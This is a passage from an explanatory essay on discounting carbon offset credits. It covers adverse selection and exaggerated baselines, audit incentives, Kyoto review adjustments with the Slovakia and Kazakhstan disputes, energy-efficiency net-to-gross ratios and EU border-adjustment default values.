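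For forest protection, the complaint about ignorance is partly right. The data rule out the small discounts in use, but the possible rates still span a roughly fivefold range, and a single rate for the whole class would be badly wrong for many projects. The figures also come from early projects, which chose their own comparison areas. Newer methods use the average rate of clearing across a whole jurisdiction, and independent organisations do the analysis, so a 91% discount based on the old projects would have little basis under the new rules. Swinfield and colleagues would prefer to issue credits only after comparing each project with similar forest, and they mention issuing fewer credits as one way to deal with the remaining uncertainty. A discount of that kind would be easier to defend because it would depend on the project's own results.

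The complaint about coarseness applies most clearly to wind power. Calel and colleagues show that a rate above 0.48 would have been too generous in India. A government that cares only about total emissions could use that finding, but better data on the average will never make a partial award right for a single wind farm. A class-wide rate seems unnecessary for destroying HFC-23 and SF6, because the percentages come from about five plants, few enough for a programme to inspect each one's records.

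Many other project types have no comparable evidence. Probst and colleagues could calculate a figure only for types that account for 19% of the credits issued so far. They found no suitable study of credited projects in waste management or industrial manufacturing, the sectors that include landfill gas and mine methane. The right rate for burning off methane is probably high, but choosing 0.8 over 0.9 would be a guess.

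The complaint about bargaining applies to all these types whenever the people who choose a number gain from a generous one. Better estimates of how much harvested firewood does not grow back had been in print for eight years when Gill-Wiehl and colleagues did their analysis, yet every project in their sample had used a higher figure.

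## How discounts change who takes part and what they claim

Even if a regulator knew exactly what share of a class of projects was additional, a crediting rate based on that share could be wrong as soon as it took effect. The share describes the projects that apply when credits are paid in full. When the payment falls, some owners drop out, and they are the ones who needed the money, because an owner who would have gone ahead anyway gains from any payment.

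This is a form of adverse selection, the tendency of a voluntary scheme to attract those who gain most from its errors.

### Ten projects at $10 a credit

Ten projects each claim 100 tonnes, and a credit sells for $10. Five would happen anyway. The other five need $2, $4, $6, $8 and $10 a tonne to go ahead. With full crediting, all ten take part, and the programme issues 1,000 credits for 500 real tonnes.

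Half of the projects are additional, so the regulator sets a rate of 0.5. Each project now earns $5 per tonne claimed, which is enough for the $2 and $4 projects but not for the other three additional projects. The five projects that would happen anyway all stay. The programme issues 350 credits for 200 real tonnes, and only two of the seven remaining projects are additional.

If the regulator resets the rate to two-sevenths, the $4 project leaves too. One in six of the remaining projects is then additional, but a rate of one-sixth would pay too little for the $2 project.

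| Crediting rate | Payment per claimed tonne | Additional projects left | Credits issued | Real tonnes | Excess credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 | 5 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| 0.5 | $5.00 | 2 | 350 | 200 | 150 |
| 2 in 7 | $2.86 | 1 | 171 | 100 | 71 |
| 1 in 6 | $1.67 | 0 | 83 | 0 | 83 |

Excess credits fall from 500 to 71, then rise slightly when the last real reduction disappears. They reach zero only if the regulator stops issuing credits.

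The first discount is still a reasonable trade. If buyers would otherwise pay $10 a tonne to cut their own emissions, the five additional projects save them $2,000 in real costs by cutting 500 tonnes for $3,000. The $2 and $4 projects account for $1,400 of that saving, so a rate of 0.5 keeps 70% of the benefit and removes 70% of the excess credits. The problem comes from resetting the rate to match the remaining participants.

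A higher credit price would change the result. At $20 a credit, projects earn $10 a tonne at a rate of 0.5, all five additional projects stay, and the programme issues 500 credits for 500 real tonnes. At $16, the resetting stops at a rate of 0.375, with three additional projects and 300 credits for 300 real tonnes. Below $12, it continues until no additional projects remain. A discount raises the price by making credits scarcer, but here the price would have to double to keep every project in.

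Lower costs have the same effect as higher prices. If the five projects needed only $1 to $5 a tonne, they would all go ahead on half credits. The wind-farm simulation resembles this case because Ruan and colleagues assumed that most farms were close enough to the hurdle rate to reach it with half credits.

Castro and Michaelowa (2010), in *The impact of discounting emission credits*, suggest that discounts could have the benefit of encouraging the more advanced developing countries to leave the CDM and take on more ambitious climate commitments. They don't expect the poorest countries to become important sellers of credits as a result unless those countries also overcome financial, technical and institutional barriers.

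### Smaller payments, stricter baselines or larger projects

In *Bigger Is Better* (2011), van Benthem and Kerr prove a general version of the ten-project result for forests. In their model, each owner knows what clearing a plot of forest would earn. If clearing would lose money, the owner keeps the forest with or without a payment. If clearing would earn something, but less than the payment, the owner keeps the forest only if paid. The regulator observes each plot's return with random error and offers to pay for every plot that looks profitable to clear. Some owners therefore receive money for forest they would have kept anyway, and others who would have accepted a payment get no offer.

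Cutting the payment drives out only the owners who can now earn more by clearing their forest. Owners who would have kept their forest anyway stay in, because taking part costs them nothing. So however the errors are distributed, a smaller payment never reduces the share of paid-for forest that was not at risk, and that share approaches 100% as the payment approaches zero.

This theorem is about the number of plots, not the number of credits. In the ten-project example, the first discount raises the share of money going to non-additional projects from 50% to 71%, as the theorem predicts. But the programme also issues fewer credits per project, so each credit represents 0.57 real tonnes instead of 0.5, and buyers pay $17.50 per real tonne instead of $20. Van Benthem and Kerr regard this kind of saving as the main reason to discount. They accept that a discount can also help the atmosphere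 if buyers have to put the saving into further cuts, as happens when a rule requires several offsets for each tonne emitted. But if no owner responds to the payment, even a very high ratio of offsets to emissions only reduces the damage.

A stricter baseline usually works better in the model. In a region with 1,000 plots whose returns follow the central case, 841 plots would stay forested without any payment and 933 would with the full payment, so the programme can save 92.

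Suppose the regulator wants a margin of safety, so it plans to issue fewer credits than the number of plots saved. If it uses the correct baseline and pays half the full rate, 894 plots stay forested. The programme saves 53 plots and issues about 27 credits. If the regulator instead raises the baseline to 870 and pays in full for each plot above it, the region still has reason to protect all 933 plots. The region then saves 92 plots and receives 63 credits. Both rules leave just under 30 saved plots uncredited, but the stricter baseline saves 39 more plots.

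A baseline can also be too strict. At 900, the region would receive only 33 credits, too few to make up for the income it would lose by not clearing, so it would leave and the programme would save nothing. Van Benthem and Kerr find that a stricter baseline doesn't always reduce the share of spurious credits. The effect depends on the distribution of errors, although the share did fall in their simulations of realistic cases.

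Making projects larger does more. In the central simulation, 45% of credits are spurious if owners can enter one plot at a time. The share falls to about 2% if each participant has to enter 100 plots or none, because errors partly cancel and owners can't enter only the plots with generous baselines. The programme then saves 9.0 plots in every 100 instead of 5.3, and total payments fall slightly.

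These gains depend on errors being largely independent. When van Benthem and Kerr made both returns and errors almost perfectly correlated between neighbouring plots, 38% of credits were spurious even with 100 plots. Millard-Ball (2013) is more pessimistic about crediting whole sectors. His transport simulations in *The Trouble With Voluntary Emissions Trading* suggest that future emissions are so hard to predict that sector-wide crediting would be extremely unattractive in practice. A strict baseline keeps countries out, and loosening it to attract more of them means paying them for reductions they did not make.

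### Shared errors and deliberate ones

*The Economics of Carbon Offsets* (Bushnell, 2010) argues that the harm from non-additional credits depends on whether baseline errors are independent or shared. Suppose policymakers expect two factories outside an emissions cap to emit 100 tonnes each, but one would really emit 80 and the other 120. The cleaner factory can sell 20 credits without changing anything. The dirtier one would have to cut 20 tonnes before earning its first credit, so it stays out. Together the factories emit the expected 200 tonnes, but the buyers of the credits emit 20 tonnes more.

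Now suppose both factories would emit 80 tonnes. They sell 40 credits for doing nothing, and buyers emit 40 tonnes more. But the factories also emit 40 tonnes less than policymakers expected, so total emissions match the plan. Emissions would have been lower without the credits, but the climate target is still met if the cap was strict enough.

A uniform discount therefore seems poorly targeted. It treats all projects as equally non-additional, and Bushnell points out that non-additional credits do the least harm in that case. If errors are independent, the projects most likely to remain viable at the smaller payment are those with the most inflated baselines. Limiting the number of offsets has a similar weakness, since these projects can undercut the others.

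The reassuring half of the argument holds only if a strict cap was set on the assumption that the factories would emit 100 tonnes each. Bushnell concedes that most observers considered the Kyoto targets too weak for this, and voluntary buyers have no mandatory cap. A shared error is therefore not much better than an independent one for most credits that companies buy voluntarily.

Bushnell distinguishes adverse selection from moral hazard, which in this market means owners act to inflate their own baselines. A country could plan a coal plant to be paid for cancelling it, or put off an efficient investment until credits are available. The best-known case involves HFC-23, a by-product of making industrial coolants. The credits for capturing it were arguably worth far more than the coolant, and critics argued that firms kept plants running or expanded them just to earn credits.

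A discount can help here, because inflating a baseline through real production costs money. Suppose a plant loses $100 on each batch of coolant but earns $300 in credits for destroying the by-product. At a rate of 0.5, the credits are worth $150, so the extra production is still profitable, but at any rate below one-third it loses money. A regulator who knows a plant is producing coolant for the credits could instead refuse to credit the extra output.

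### A discount as a substitute for a tighter cap

*What is the Optimal Offsets Discount under a Second-Best Cap & Trade Policy?* (Klemick, 2012) gives the most favourable result for discounts. It divides an economy into three sectors: one with an emissions cap, one that sells offsets to the capped sector, and one outside both schemes. When the offset sector cuts production, some of the output and its emissions move to the uncovered sector.

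If the government can set the cap correctly, the best discount equals the leakage rate, which is the share of each reduction that reappears elsewhere. When a tenth reappears, the crediting rate should be 0.9. Non-additional credits don't justify a further discount in this case, because the government can tighten the cap to make up for them.

The answer changes if the cap or the offset baseline is too lenient and the government can't change it. The price of an emission allowance is then lower than the damage done by a tonne of emissions, and Klemick's formula adds a second deduction:

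crediting rate = 1 − L − (1 − P ÷ D) × C ÷ R

Here L is the share of each reduction that leaks, P is the allowance price, D is the damage per tonne, and C is how many tonnes the offset sector's emissions are below its baseline. R measures how strongly the sector responds to the rate. If raising the rate by 0.1 would bring 25 more tonnes of reductions, R is 250.

With leakage of 10%, a price of $15, damage of $20 and 100 tonnes below the baseline, the second deduction is 0.25 × 100 ÷ 250, or 0.1, so the best rate is 0.8. If reductions responded twice as strongly to the rate, the deduction would fall to 0.05. A regulator who expects many genuine projects to leave should therefore discount less, which fits the ten-project example.

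Klemick points out that calling this an additionality discount could be misleading, because it may be justified even when every credit is real. If buyers need five offsets to cover four tonnes of emissions, the economy has to cut emissions more, much as it would under a tighter cap.

Van Benthem and Kerr call discounting inefficient, while Klemick finds that it is sometimes the best policy available. The disagreement comes mostly from their assumptions. Van Benthem and Kerr's main model has no leakage, and they compare policies as though governments adjust the cap to reach the same global emissions. Klemick's second deduction applies only if the cap remains too weak. Klemick also focuses on whole sectors or countries, partly to avoid the problem of self-selection by individual firms. The model assumes that the offset sector takes part, so a lower rate may lead it to cut less but not to leave.

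That assumption is reasonable for a country deciding whether to join a treaty, but less so for ten separate kiln owners, and Bushnell is probably right to worry about which of them remain. Even so, the first discount in the example reduces the extra emissions from 500 tonnes to 150, and a government with no power to tighten the cap might reasonably accept that. Klemick leaves out measurement error and the later loss of stored carbon, so the formula can't be used to set a discount for either.

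### Claiming more to receive the same

Owners who stay can also respond by claiming more. If all ten projects expect a rate of 0.5 and claim 200 tonnes each, the programme again issues 1,000 credits for 500 real tonnes. The brickworks could claim 200 tonnes by raising its baseline from 300 tonnes to 400.

The rules have often left plenty of room for this. Carbon Market Watch's *Error log* (2023) describes how researchers recreated the baselines that the rules would have allowed for forest projects. On average, the highest baseline for a project was 14 times the lowest. A developer with that much choice could easily cancel out a 50% discount without breaking a rule.

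If reviewers notice and halve the rate again, honest owners lose most. A project that truthfully claims 100 tonnes gets 25 credits, while one that inflates its claim to 200 tonnes gets 50. Owners who could have been honest under full crediting then have a reason to exaggerate too.

A discount may not make exaggeration more profitable. At a rate of 0.5, each false tonne earns $5 instead of $10, so an owner who weighs that gain against the risk of being caught should exaggerate less.

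The pressure to exaggerate is strongest for owners who need a fixed sum. In the ten-project example, the $6 project needs $600 but earns only $500 from an honest claim. If its owner claims 120 tonnes, the project receives 60 credits, earns $600 and goes ahead. The exaggeration helps the climate in this case, because the 60 credits represent 100 real tonnes. But the five owners who would have gone ahead anyway can inflate their claims just as easily, and reviewers need a discount because they cannot tell these owners from the others.

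Who writes the baseline also matters. Liu and Cui (2017), in *Baseline manipulation in voluntary carbon offset programs*, modelled schemes in which participants write their own baselines. In the model, participants that emit more are more likely to manipulate the baseline. They applied the model to American commercial buildings and found that baselines were often too high even when a third party verified them. They suggest that only invited emitters with relatively low past emissions should write baselines.

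Probst and colleagues also report that many developers pick favourable data or make unrealistic assumptions. This suggests that developers facing a larger discount would already know how to inflate a claim. It doesn't show that discounts cause exaggeration, because most of the developers who did this faced only small deductions.

### Audits, penalties and better evidence

An audit deters exaggeration only if the owner has something to lose. Suppose an owner could falsely claim an extra 100 tonnes, worth $500 at a rate of 0.5. If auditors check one claim in ten and always find the lie, but only cancel the false credits, the owner still gains $450 on average. To make lying unprofitable, the programme has to add a fine of more than $4,500. If auditors check one claim in four, a fine above $1,500 is enough. The discount makes honesty somewhat easier to enforce, because both fines would have to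 be twice as large with full crediting.

The regulator can audit some participants more often than others. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) models a regulator that chooses a separate audit probability for each possible report, with a penalty that depends on both the report and the truth. A crediting programme could likewise check unusually large claims more often, such as one from a brickworks that claims twice as much as similar ones.

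Carbon markets have been weak on both audits and penalties. Carbon Market Watch found that forest auditors could treat their work as a box-ticking exercise. Cabiyo and Field add that there is no widespread recourse when a programme has issued too many credits, so the climate bears the risk. A shared reserve of credits could cover some of the loss, but it would spread that loss over honest and dishonest projects alike, and it might be too small. California's reserve for forest projects held 24.6 million credits in October 2020, less than the 30.0 million that *Systematic over‐crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program* estimates the programme issued in error.

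Auditors can't observe the counterfactual, but they can look for contradictions, for example by comparing the return a developer reports to the regulator with the return it promises investors.

A discount that shrinks as the evidence improves gives owners another reason to be accurate. In *Pricing Monitoring Uncertainty in Climate Policy*, Bellassen and Shishlov (2016) modelled how profit-seeking firms respond to different rules on measurement error. The best rules for voluntary schemes were a discount proportional to the uncertainty, or a maximum uncertainty below which firms could choose their own level. Both reduced the harm from adverse selection, especially among firms whose only income from cutting emissions was the carbon payment. Programmes that fill gaps in a claimant's data with unfavourable default values rely on a similar incentive.

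The same approach could help with additionality if additional projects could prove they are additional more cheaply than others could. Suppose the five additional projects in the example can show that they need the money, at a cost of $1 a tonne, and the other five can't. The programme offers a rate of 0.9 with this evidence and 0.2 without it. The $2, $4, $6 and $8 projects go ahead and receive 360 credits, and the five non-additional projects receive 100. The programme issues 460 credits for 400 tonnes of real reductions, which is twice the real reductions under the flat 0.5 rate, with less than half the excess credits.

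Owners might also reveal what they know by choosing between contracts. Mason and Plantinga (2011), in *Contracting for Impure Public Goods*, studied contracts for forest owners, some of whom would keep forest without payment. As van Benthem and Kerr describe it, each contract combines a fee the owner pays with a payment per unit of forest. Owners who would have kept a lot of forest anyway gain most from a high payment per unit, so the regulator can charge a larger fee for the contract that offers it and recover some of the money. This wouldn't help with the ten projects, which are all the same size and either go ahead or don't, so a fee would have the same effect as a lower payment.

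Bushnell suggests randomised trials, in which a programme lets some applicants sell credits and keeps others as a comparison group. If emissions rise unusually among firms that become eligible, those firms are probably inflating their baselines. A trial could also estimate the share of applicants whose projects are additional, but the regulator would have to repeat it whenever the rate changed. With full crediting, a trial of the ten projects would show that half were additional, and at a rate of 0.5, two in seven. Repeated trials would eventually show that at $10 a credit, no rate above zero makes the credits match the real reductions.

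## Reviewers who already adjust self-reported figures

A crediting programme can discount a developer's figures because the developer needs the programme's approval. Governments are harder to overrule because they negotiate the rules for checking their own figures. The Kyoto Protocol still let outside experts replace a government's emissions figure with a less favourable one, which then counted in assessing whether the country met its legal target.

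The Kyoto Protocol limited the emissions of most industrialised countries from 2008 to 2012, usually relative to 1990 levels, and a second period ran from 2013 to 2020. Each country submitted a yearly inventory of its emissions to the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), and an international team of experts reviewed it. Decision 20/CMP.1, in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2006), explains how the team could adjust the figures.

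### From a faulty figure to a replacement

A team could adjust an inventory only if it was incomplete or did not follow the methods of the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). It could also start the adjustment procedure if a country had not explained its figures well enough for anyone to check them. A wide margin of error alone did not justify an adjustment. Forest standards, by contrast, deduct more as the margin of error widens, even when the claimant has followed every rule.

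The country always had a chance to correct the problem first. The team had to send its list of problems within 25 weeks of the inventory's due date. UNFCCC guidance for the 2014 reviews calls the list of problems left over from the review week the "Saturday Paper". The country then had six weeks to comment and, if the team asked, submit revised estimates. If problems remained, the team had eight weeks to calculate adjustments and draft its report, and the country then had four weeks to accept or reject the adjustments.

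To adjust a figure, the team first made its own estimate. It replaced only the faulty part where it could, so if only the emission factor (the emissions per unit of fuel) was bad, the team kept the country's fuel data. The preferred method was the IPCC's simplest one, with standard values. If that was impossible, the team could extrapolate from the country's earlier figures, use a related indicator such as economic output, infer emissions of one gas from those of another, or use an average from similar countries. Under the rules, teams were not supposed to spend long searching for national data that the country had not provided.

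The team then multiplied its estimate by a conservativeness factor:

M × CF = adjusted estimate

M is the team's estimate, or the part of the calculation it replaced, and CF is the factor. The factor depends on how uncertain that type of figure usually is:

| Uncertainty of the figure | Value used for the whole band | Factor for emissions in a target year | Factor for emissions in the base year |
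|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 7% | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Over 10%, up to 30% | 20% | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| Over 30%, up to 50% | 40% | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Over 50%, up to 100% | 75% | 1.21 | 0.82 |
| Over 100% | 150% | 1.37 | 0.73 |

The base-year factors are below 1 because a country with higher emissions in 1990 received a larger allowance. The factors in both columns therefore adjust the figures to the country's disadvantage.

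The factors for target years come from the 75th percentile of a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve that suits quantities that cannot fall below zero. They can be reproduced by treating the team's estimate as the middle of the distribution and the uncertainty, U, as the upper end of a 95% interval:

CF = (1 + U)^0.344

The exponent is 0.6745 ÷ 1.96, or 0.344, because the 75th percentile of a bell curve lies 0.6745 standard deviations above the middle and the upper end of a 95% interval lies 1.96 above it. With an uncertainty of 75%, the factor is 1.75^0.344, or 1.21.

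If the team's estimate is sound, true emissions have about a one-in-four chance of exceeding the adjusted figure. That is slightly stricter than the forest standards, which accept about one in three. The chance varies somewhat because each factor applies to a whole band of uncertainties. Figures with uncertainties of 51% and 100% both get a factor of 1.21, but the chance that the adjusted figure is still too low is about 18% for the first and 30% for the second.

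Most of the uncertainties come from IPCC guidance, but experts used their judgement to choose a range where the guidance gave none and nobody could calculate one. A team could also depart from the tables in exceptional cases if it justified doing so. Consistency was an early concern, and UNFCCC (2008) records that governments asked the lead reviewers to discuss it. In a 2014 technical paper, the UNFCCC secretariat proposed updated factors for the second period.

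### Two million tonnes of methane

Suppose a country reports 1.6 million tonnes of methane emissions from its energy industries, measured in carbon dioxide equivalent, and can't explain its emission factor. The review team uses a standard value instead and gets 2.0 million tonnes. It then multiplies that by 1.21, the conservativeness factor for methane from energy industries, to get an adjusted figure of 2.42 million tonnes.

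The country now has to cover another 820,000 tonnes under its target. About half of that corrects the apparent error, and the rest is a margin of caution that the country could have avoided by documenting its figures.

If the fuel data had been faulty instead of the emission factor, the margin would have been much smaller. The conservativeness factor for fuel data in this category is 1.02, so a corrected estimate of 2.0 million tonnes would become 2.04 million.

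An adjustment could never help the country, so it gained nothing by submitting a poor inventory in the hope that reviewers would improve it. If it had reported 2.5 million tonnes using a faulty method, the team would have left that figure alone, because 2.42 million is lower.

The country could still replace an adjusted figure for a target year by submitting a better estimate that reviewers accepted, at the latest with its inventory for 2012. Most carbon crediting methods offer no such way to recover a deduction. Adjustments to the base year, however, became permanent once the country's allowance was set.

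A country could also lose access to Kyoto's carbon trading if its inventory failed the reporting requirements. Under a companion decision, 15/CMP.1, an inventory failed if adjustments raised a year's emissions by more than 7%, or if the yearly percentages added up to more than 20%.

### Slovakia and Kazakhstan

If a country rejected an adjustment, the dispute went to the enforcement branch of the Protocol's Compliance Committee, which had twelve weeks to decide. The branch had ten members with legal experience. If they could not agree, a decision needed a three-quarters majority that included most of the members from each of two groups, broadly the industrialised and the developing countries.

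The branch had considered only one such dispute by September 2013, from Slovakia, according to the UNFCCC's *Proposed amendments to the rules of procedure* (2013). The UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee* lists four other countries before the branch in the year to October 2012, but their cases concerned other alleged breaches.

The number of disputes understates the use of adjustments, because a country that accepted one had no reason to appeal. It is also a poor measure of how often reviewers found errors. The UNFCCC's *Annual report on the technical review of greenhouse gas inventories* (2010) counts 38 published reviews of countries' initial reports, of which 35 raised no formal question of compliance because the countries had resolved potential problems during the review. The threat of an adjustment probably encouraged them to do so, though they also wanted to qualify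 for carbon trading.

For Slovakia, the reviewers recommended 14 adjustments, which together raised its emissions figures for 2008 and 2009 by 0.8% each. Nine concerned road transport, where Slovakia had not explained the values it used in a computer model. The other five concerned industrial gases in products such as foam and fire extinguishers. Slovakia had reported no emissions of these gases, but the reviewers found them in neighbouring countries with similar economies.

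Slovakia explained its transport model at a hearing in July 2012. The experts advising the branch, including one from the original review team, agreed that the nine transport adjustments were no longer necessary. Slovakia then accepted the other five. The UNFCCC's *Decision on a disagreement whether to apply adjustments to inventories* (2012) reports the experts' view that Slovakia could have avoided all 14 adjustments by answering the reviewers' questions properly.

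The branch dropped nine adjustments, nearly two-thirds of the total. The reviewers had made those nine because explanations were missing, and the procedure produced those explanations, so dropping the adjustments doesn't mean the reviewers did poorly. The result would have been worse in a system with no appeal, because Slovakia's transport emissions would have stayed too high in the accounts.

Kazakhstan's dispute involved much more carbon. Reviewers recommended 14 adjustments to its emissions for 2013 to 2015, and it rejected the one for coking coal, which steelmakers turn into coke. The reviewers thought Kazakhstan had left a large amount of coal out of its estimates. Kazakhstan revised its data for 2015 but did not show whether almost a third of the coal in the new total had been burned or used another way. It also used unusually low values for the coal's energy and carbon content without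 justifying them.

The adjustment added 5.8% to Kazakhstan's total emissions for 2013, 9.0% for 2014 and 3.0% for 2015. Kazakhstan objected that steel production had not changed enough to explain such swings. The experts replied that the adjustments measured only the missing emissions, which could vary from year to year even if the total did not. The UNFCCC's *Preliminary decision on a disagreement whether to apply an adjustment to inventories* (2019) upheld the adjustment, subject to a final decision, but Kazakhstan still rejected it.

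The branch could enter a figure in the accounts without Kazakhstan's agreement, but it had less power to give that figure practical effect. Climate Case Chart's *Non-compliance procedure of Kazakhstan under the Kyoto Protocol* reports that the branch also declared the country in breach of reporting rules, and that the committee's chairman found shortcomings in the plan Kazakhstan submitted in January 2020. In October 2021 Kazakhstan had still not ratified the amendment containing its emissions target.

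### What the reviews cost and changed

Pulles (2016) estimates in *Did the UNFCCC review process improve the national GHG inventory submissions?* that experts and UNFCCC staff spent about 4,000 working days a year on reviews. The estimate comes from a survey of about 200 people involved, of whom 46 replied. A review with a country visit took roughly 150 working days, and one conducted from the UNFCCC's offices took 83.

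Pulles then compared what each country reported for 2008 in five successive inventories. The estimates fell about as often as they rose, whereas we would have expected them to rise if reviews were correcting a tendency to report too little. Nearly all the changes were within the inventories' margins of error, which are usually 3 to 8% of a country's total emissions. Land use and forestry were an exception. Some countries reported in one inventory that their land released carbon in 2008, and in another that it absorbed carbon that year.

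Pulles considers the reviews out of proportion to the problems they address. He suggests that review teams ignore any problem that would change a total by less than a half or a third of its margin of error, provided the inventory is otherwise well documented. All 14 of Slovakia's adjustments would probably have fallen below that limit, but Kazakhstan's adjustments for 2013 and 2014 would not.

The comparison suggests that most of the routine corrections were too small to be worth much effort, but it doesn't rule out a larger effect from the reviews as a whole. Countries knew that experts would check their inventories, and some might have reported less if nobody had been checking. Pulles accepts that reviews may deter cheating and increase confidence in the figures. The comparison also starts after most countries had set up their reporting systems, so it misses any improvements they made while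 preparing for the first reviews.

A lack of money also began to limit reviews. The UNFCCC's *Technical review of greenhouse gas inventories* (2021) reports that the secretariat could organise individual reviews for only 21 of the 42 inventories submitted that year.

### Paris reviewers can comment but not correct

The Paris Agreement of 2015 has no equivalent of the Kyoto adjustment. Expert teams still check whether countries' reports follow the agreed guidelines, consider each country's progress toward its target, and recommend improvements. But they can't replace a country's figure with their own.

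Article 13 of the Paris Agreement requires the reporting and review system to be non-intrusive, non-punitive and respectful of national sovereignty. The detailed rules in Decision 18/CMA.1, from 2018, also forbid reviewers from making political judgements or assessing whether a country's target or domestic policies are adequate. Developing countries can claim flexibility in how they report, and reviewers may not question whether they need it.

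If a report has significant and persistent inconsistencies with the guidelines, a separate committee may take up the matter only with the country's consent. The committee can offer advice and recommend an action plan, but it cannot impose penalties.

Reviewers gave up the power to adjust reported figures as the number of countries under review grew from about 40 to nearly 200. Pulles calculated that even a review every two years would double the workload. The change also reflects a different kind of commitment. Kyoto set legally binding limits, so governments needed an agreed figure to compare with each limit. Under Paris, each country chooses its own target and is not legally required to meet it.

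### What Kyoto reviewers never estimated

Even at their most powerful, Kyoto reviewers only corrected estimates of emissions that had occurred, and never estimated what a country would have emitted without its climate policies. The base year was in the past, so reviewers could check its inventory much as they checked any other year's.

Reviewers had no reason to ask why a country's emissions fell. This made their task easier, but it also meant that a country could meet its target without making any effort. As Pulles notes, much of the fall in emissions after 1990 came from economic changes in the former Soviet Union and central Europe. If a steelworks closed because nobody wanted its steel, the fall in emissions was real, and an accurate inventory counted it in full.

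The same volume of decisions contains one discount for things that would have happened anyway. Forests absorb more carbon when the air contains more carbon dioxide or when nitrogen pollution fertilises the soil, and young forests absorb carbon as they grow, whatever the current government does. Governments wanted to exclude these effects from the credit for managing forests. According to the UNFCCC text, they used as a guide a 3% limit and an 85% discount, which would count only about 15 of every 100 tonnes absorbed.

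Governments agreed on a table of national caps among themselves rather than asking reviewers to estimate how much of each country's claimed effort would have happened anyway. They also took account of national circumstances, including how much effort each country needed to meet its target. Russia's cap later rose from 17.63 to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year. When reviewers corrected an inventory, by contrast, they could work from technical tables.

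### Customers who would have bought the fridge anyway

Energy regulators in the United States estimate what customers would have done without an energy company's help and reduce the company's claimed savings accordingly. Many states require electricity and gas companies to help customers save energy, for example with rebates on efficient fridges, and some pay the companies a bonus based on the savings. A company has reason to count every fridge bought with a rebate, including those customers would have bought anyway.

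Regulators call the first figure gross savings and the part that the programme caused net savings. The net-to-gross ratio converts one to the other:

net-to-gross ratio = 1 − free-ridership + spillover

Free-ridership is the share of gross savings from customers who would have acted anyway. Spillover is the extra savings, as a share of gross savings, from people the programme influenced without giving them a rebate. If 1,000 fridges each save 100 kilowatt-hours a year, gross savings are 100,000 kilowatt-hours. With free-ridership of 40% and spillover of 5%, the ratio is 0.65 and the company can claim 65,000 kilowatt-hours.

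This is a crediting rate for a class of claims, like the rate for the 100 brickworks. Regulators have used such ratios for decades. California's default values have included 0.55 for established household programmes, 0.60 for established commercial ones, 0.70 for programmes less than about two years old, and 0.85 for some programmes serving hard-to-reach customers. The higher figures reflect a reasonable guess that fewer of those customers would have acted without the programme.

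When a regulator wants better evidence than a default ratio, evaluators usually ask the customers. California's method for businesses gives each customer three scores from 0 to 10. They reflect how much the programme influenced the choice and timing of the equipment, how much it mattered compared with other reasons, and what the customer would have done without it. The ratio is the average of the three scores divided by 10, so a customer with scores of 8, 6 and 4 gets 0.6.

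That average can differ from the probability that the programme caused the purchase. If a customer would certainly have bought the same equipment at the same time without the programme, they score 0 on the last question, but they might still give the programme 8 and 6 on the other two. The ratio would then be 0.47, although the programme saved nothing. Evaluators check for inconsistent answers, but a customer can sincerely consider a programme important even if they would have bought the equipment anyway.

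Surveys can also be wrong in either direction. People like to think of themselves as responsible, so some say they would have bought the efficient model anyway when they would not have. Others exaggerate the rebate's influence because they want rebates to continue. And customers may not know how a programme affected them. If a shop stocks efficient fridges only because of the rebates, a buyer who says "I would have chosen this one anyway" is overlooking the programme's effect on the choice.

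Economists have tried to avoid these problems by looking at what people do. Boomhower and Davis (2014), in *A credible approach for measuring inframarginal participation in energy efficiency programs*, studied a Mexican scheme that offered larger subsidies to households on one side of an eligibility threshold. They compared households just above and just below the threshold and estimated that about half of participants would have replaced their appliances without a subsidy.

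In *Consumers' Response to State Energy Efficient Appliance Rebate Programs*, Houde and Aldy (2017) studied rebates from the American stimulus package of 2009 and found a higher share. About 70% of the people who claimed a rebate would have bought the efficient appliance anyway, and another 15 to 20% had only moved their purchase by a few weeks. The implied ratio is about 0.10 to 0.15, before any spillover. The rebates were short-lived and well publicised, so this ratio may not apply to an ordinary utility programme, but it is far enough below 0.55 to cast doubt on any untested default.

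For some programmes, evaluators don't need a ratio. A company that sends households letters comparing their energy use with their neighbours' can choose the recipients at random. The difference in average energy use between households that got letters and those that didn't is already the net saving.

Utilities have accepted net-to-gross ratios in principle more readily than they have accepted particular results. California's utilities could earn bonuses for the savings they achieved from 2006 to 2008. The regulator's staff later evaluated the programmes and found much smaller savings than the utilities had claimed, partly because of lower net-to-gross ratios. The utilities disputed the evaluation. In December 2010 the regulator awarded them another $68 million, based largely on assumptions made before the programmes began rather than on its staff's findings.

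The companies' complaint was fair because they had planned their spending around the earlier ratios. Illinois has dealt with this by setting ratios before each programme year, so new evidence affects only later claims. This makes a discount easier to accept, but the regulator may have to keep using a ratio it knows is wrong until the next year begins.

### Default values at the European border

The European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism charges importers for the emissions from making goods such as steel, aluminium, cement and fertiliser. It took full effect in January 2026, though importers do not have to buy certificates for that year's goods until 2027. An importer can use the producer's actual emissions if an accredited verifier has confirmed them, and otherwise must use a default value.

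The default is normally the exporting country's average for that product, plus a mark-up. Under rules the European Commission adopted in December 2025, the mark-up for most goods is 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028. For fertilisers it is 1%. If a country has no reliable data, the Commission uses the average of the ten exporting countries with the highest emissions for that product.

Suppose a country's steel mills emit 2.0 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel on average. The default is 2.2 tonnes in 2026 and 2.6 from 2028. A mill that emits 1.8 tonnes can reduce its customers' bill by paying for verification, and the saving doubles from 0.4 tonnes to 0.8 as the mark-up rises. (The charge itself is lower than these figures suggest, because importers get a deduction for the free allowances that European producers still receive.)

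A mill that emits 3.0 tonnes has no reason to seek verification, because even the 2028 default understates its emissions by 0.4 tonnes. A mark-up on an average therefore overstates emissions for most producers but understates them for the dirtiest, which are the most likely to rely on it.

Like a Kyoto adjustment, the default concerns actual emissions and involves no counterfactual. Because the EU controls access to its own market, it doesn't need the exporting government to agree with the figure. But the levy as a whole is still disputed, and Russia challenged it at the World Trade Organization in May 2025.

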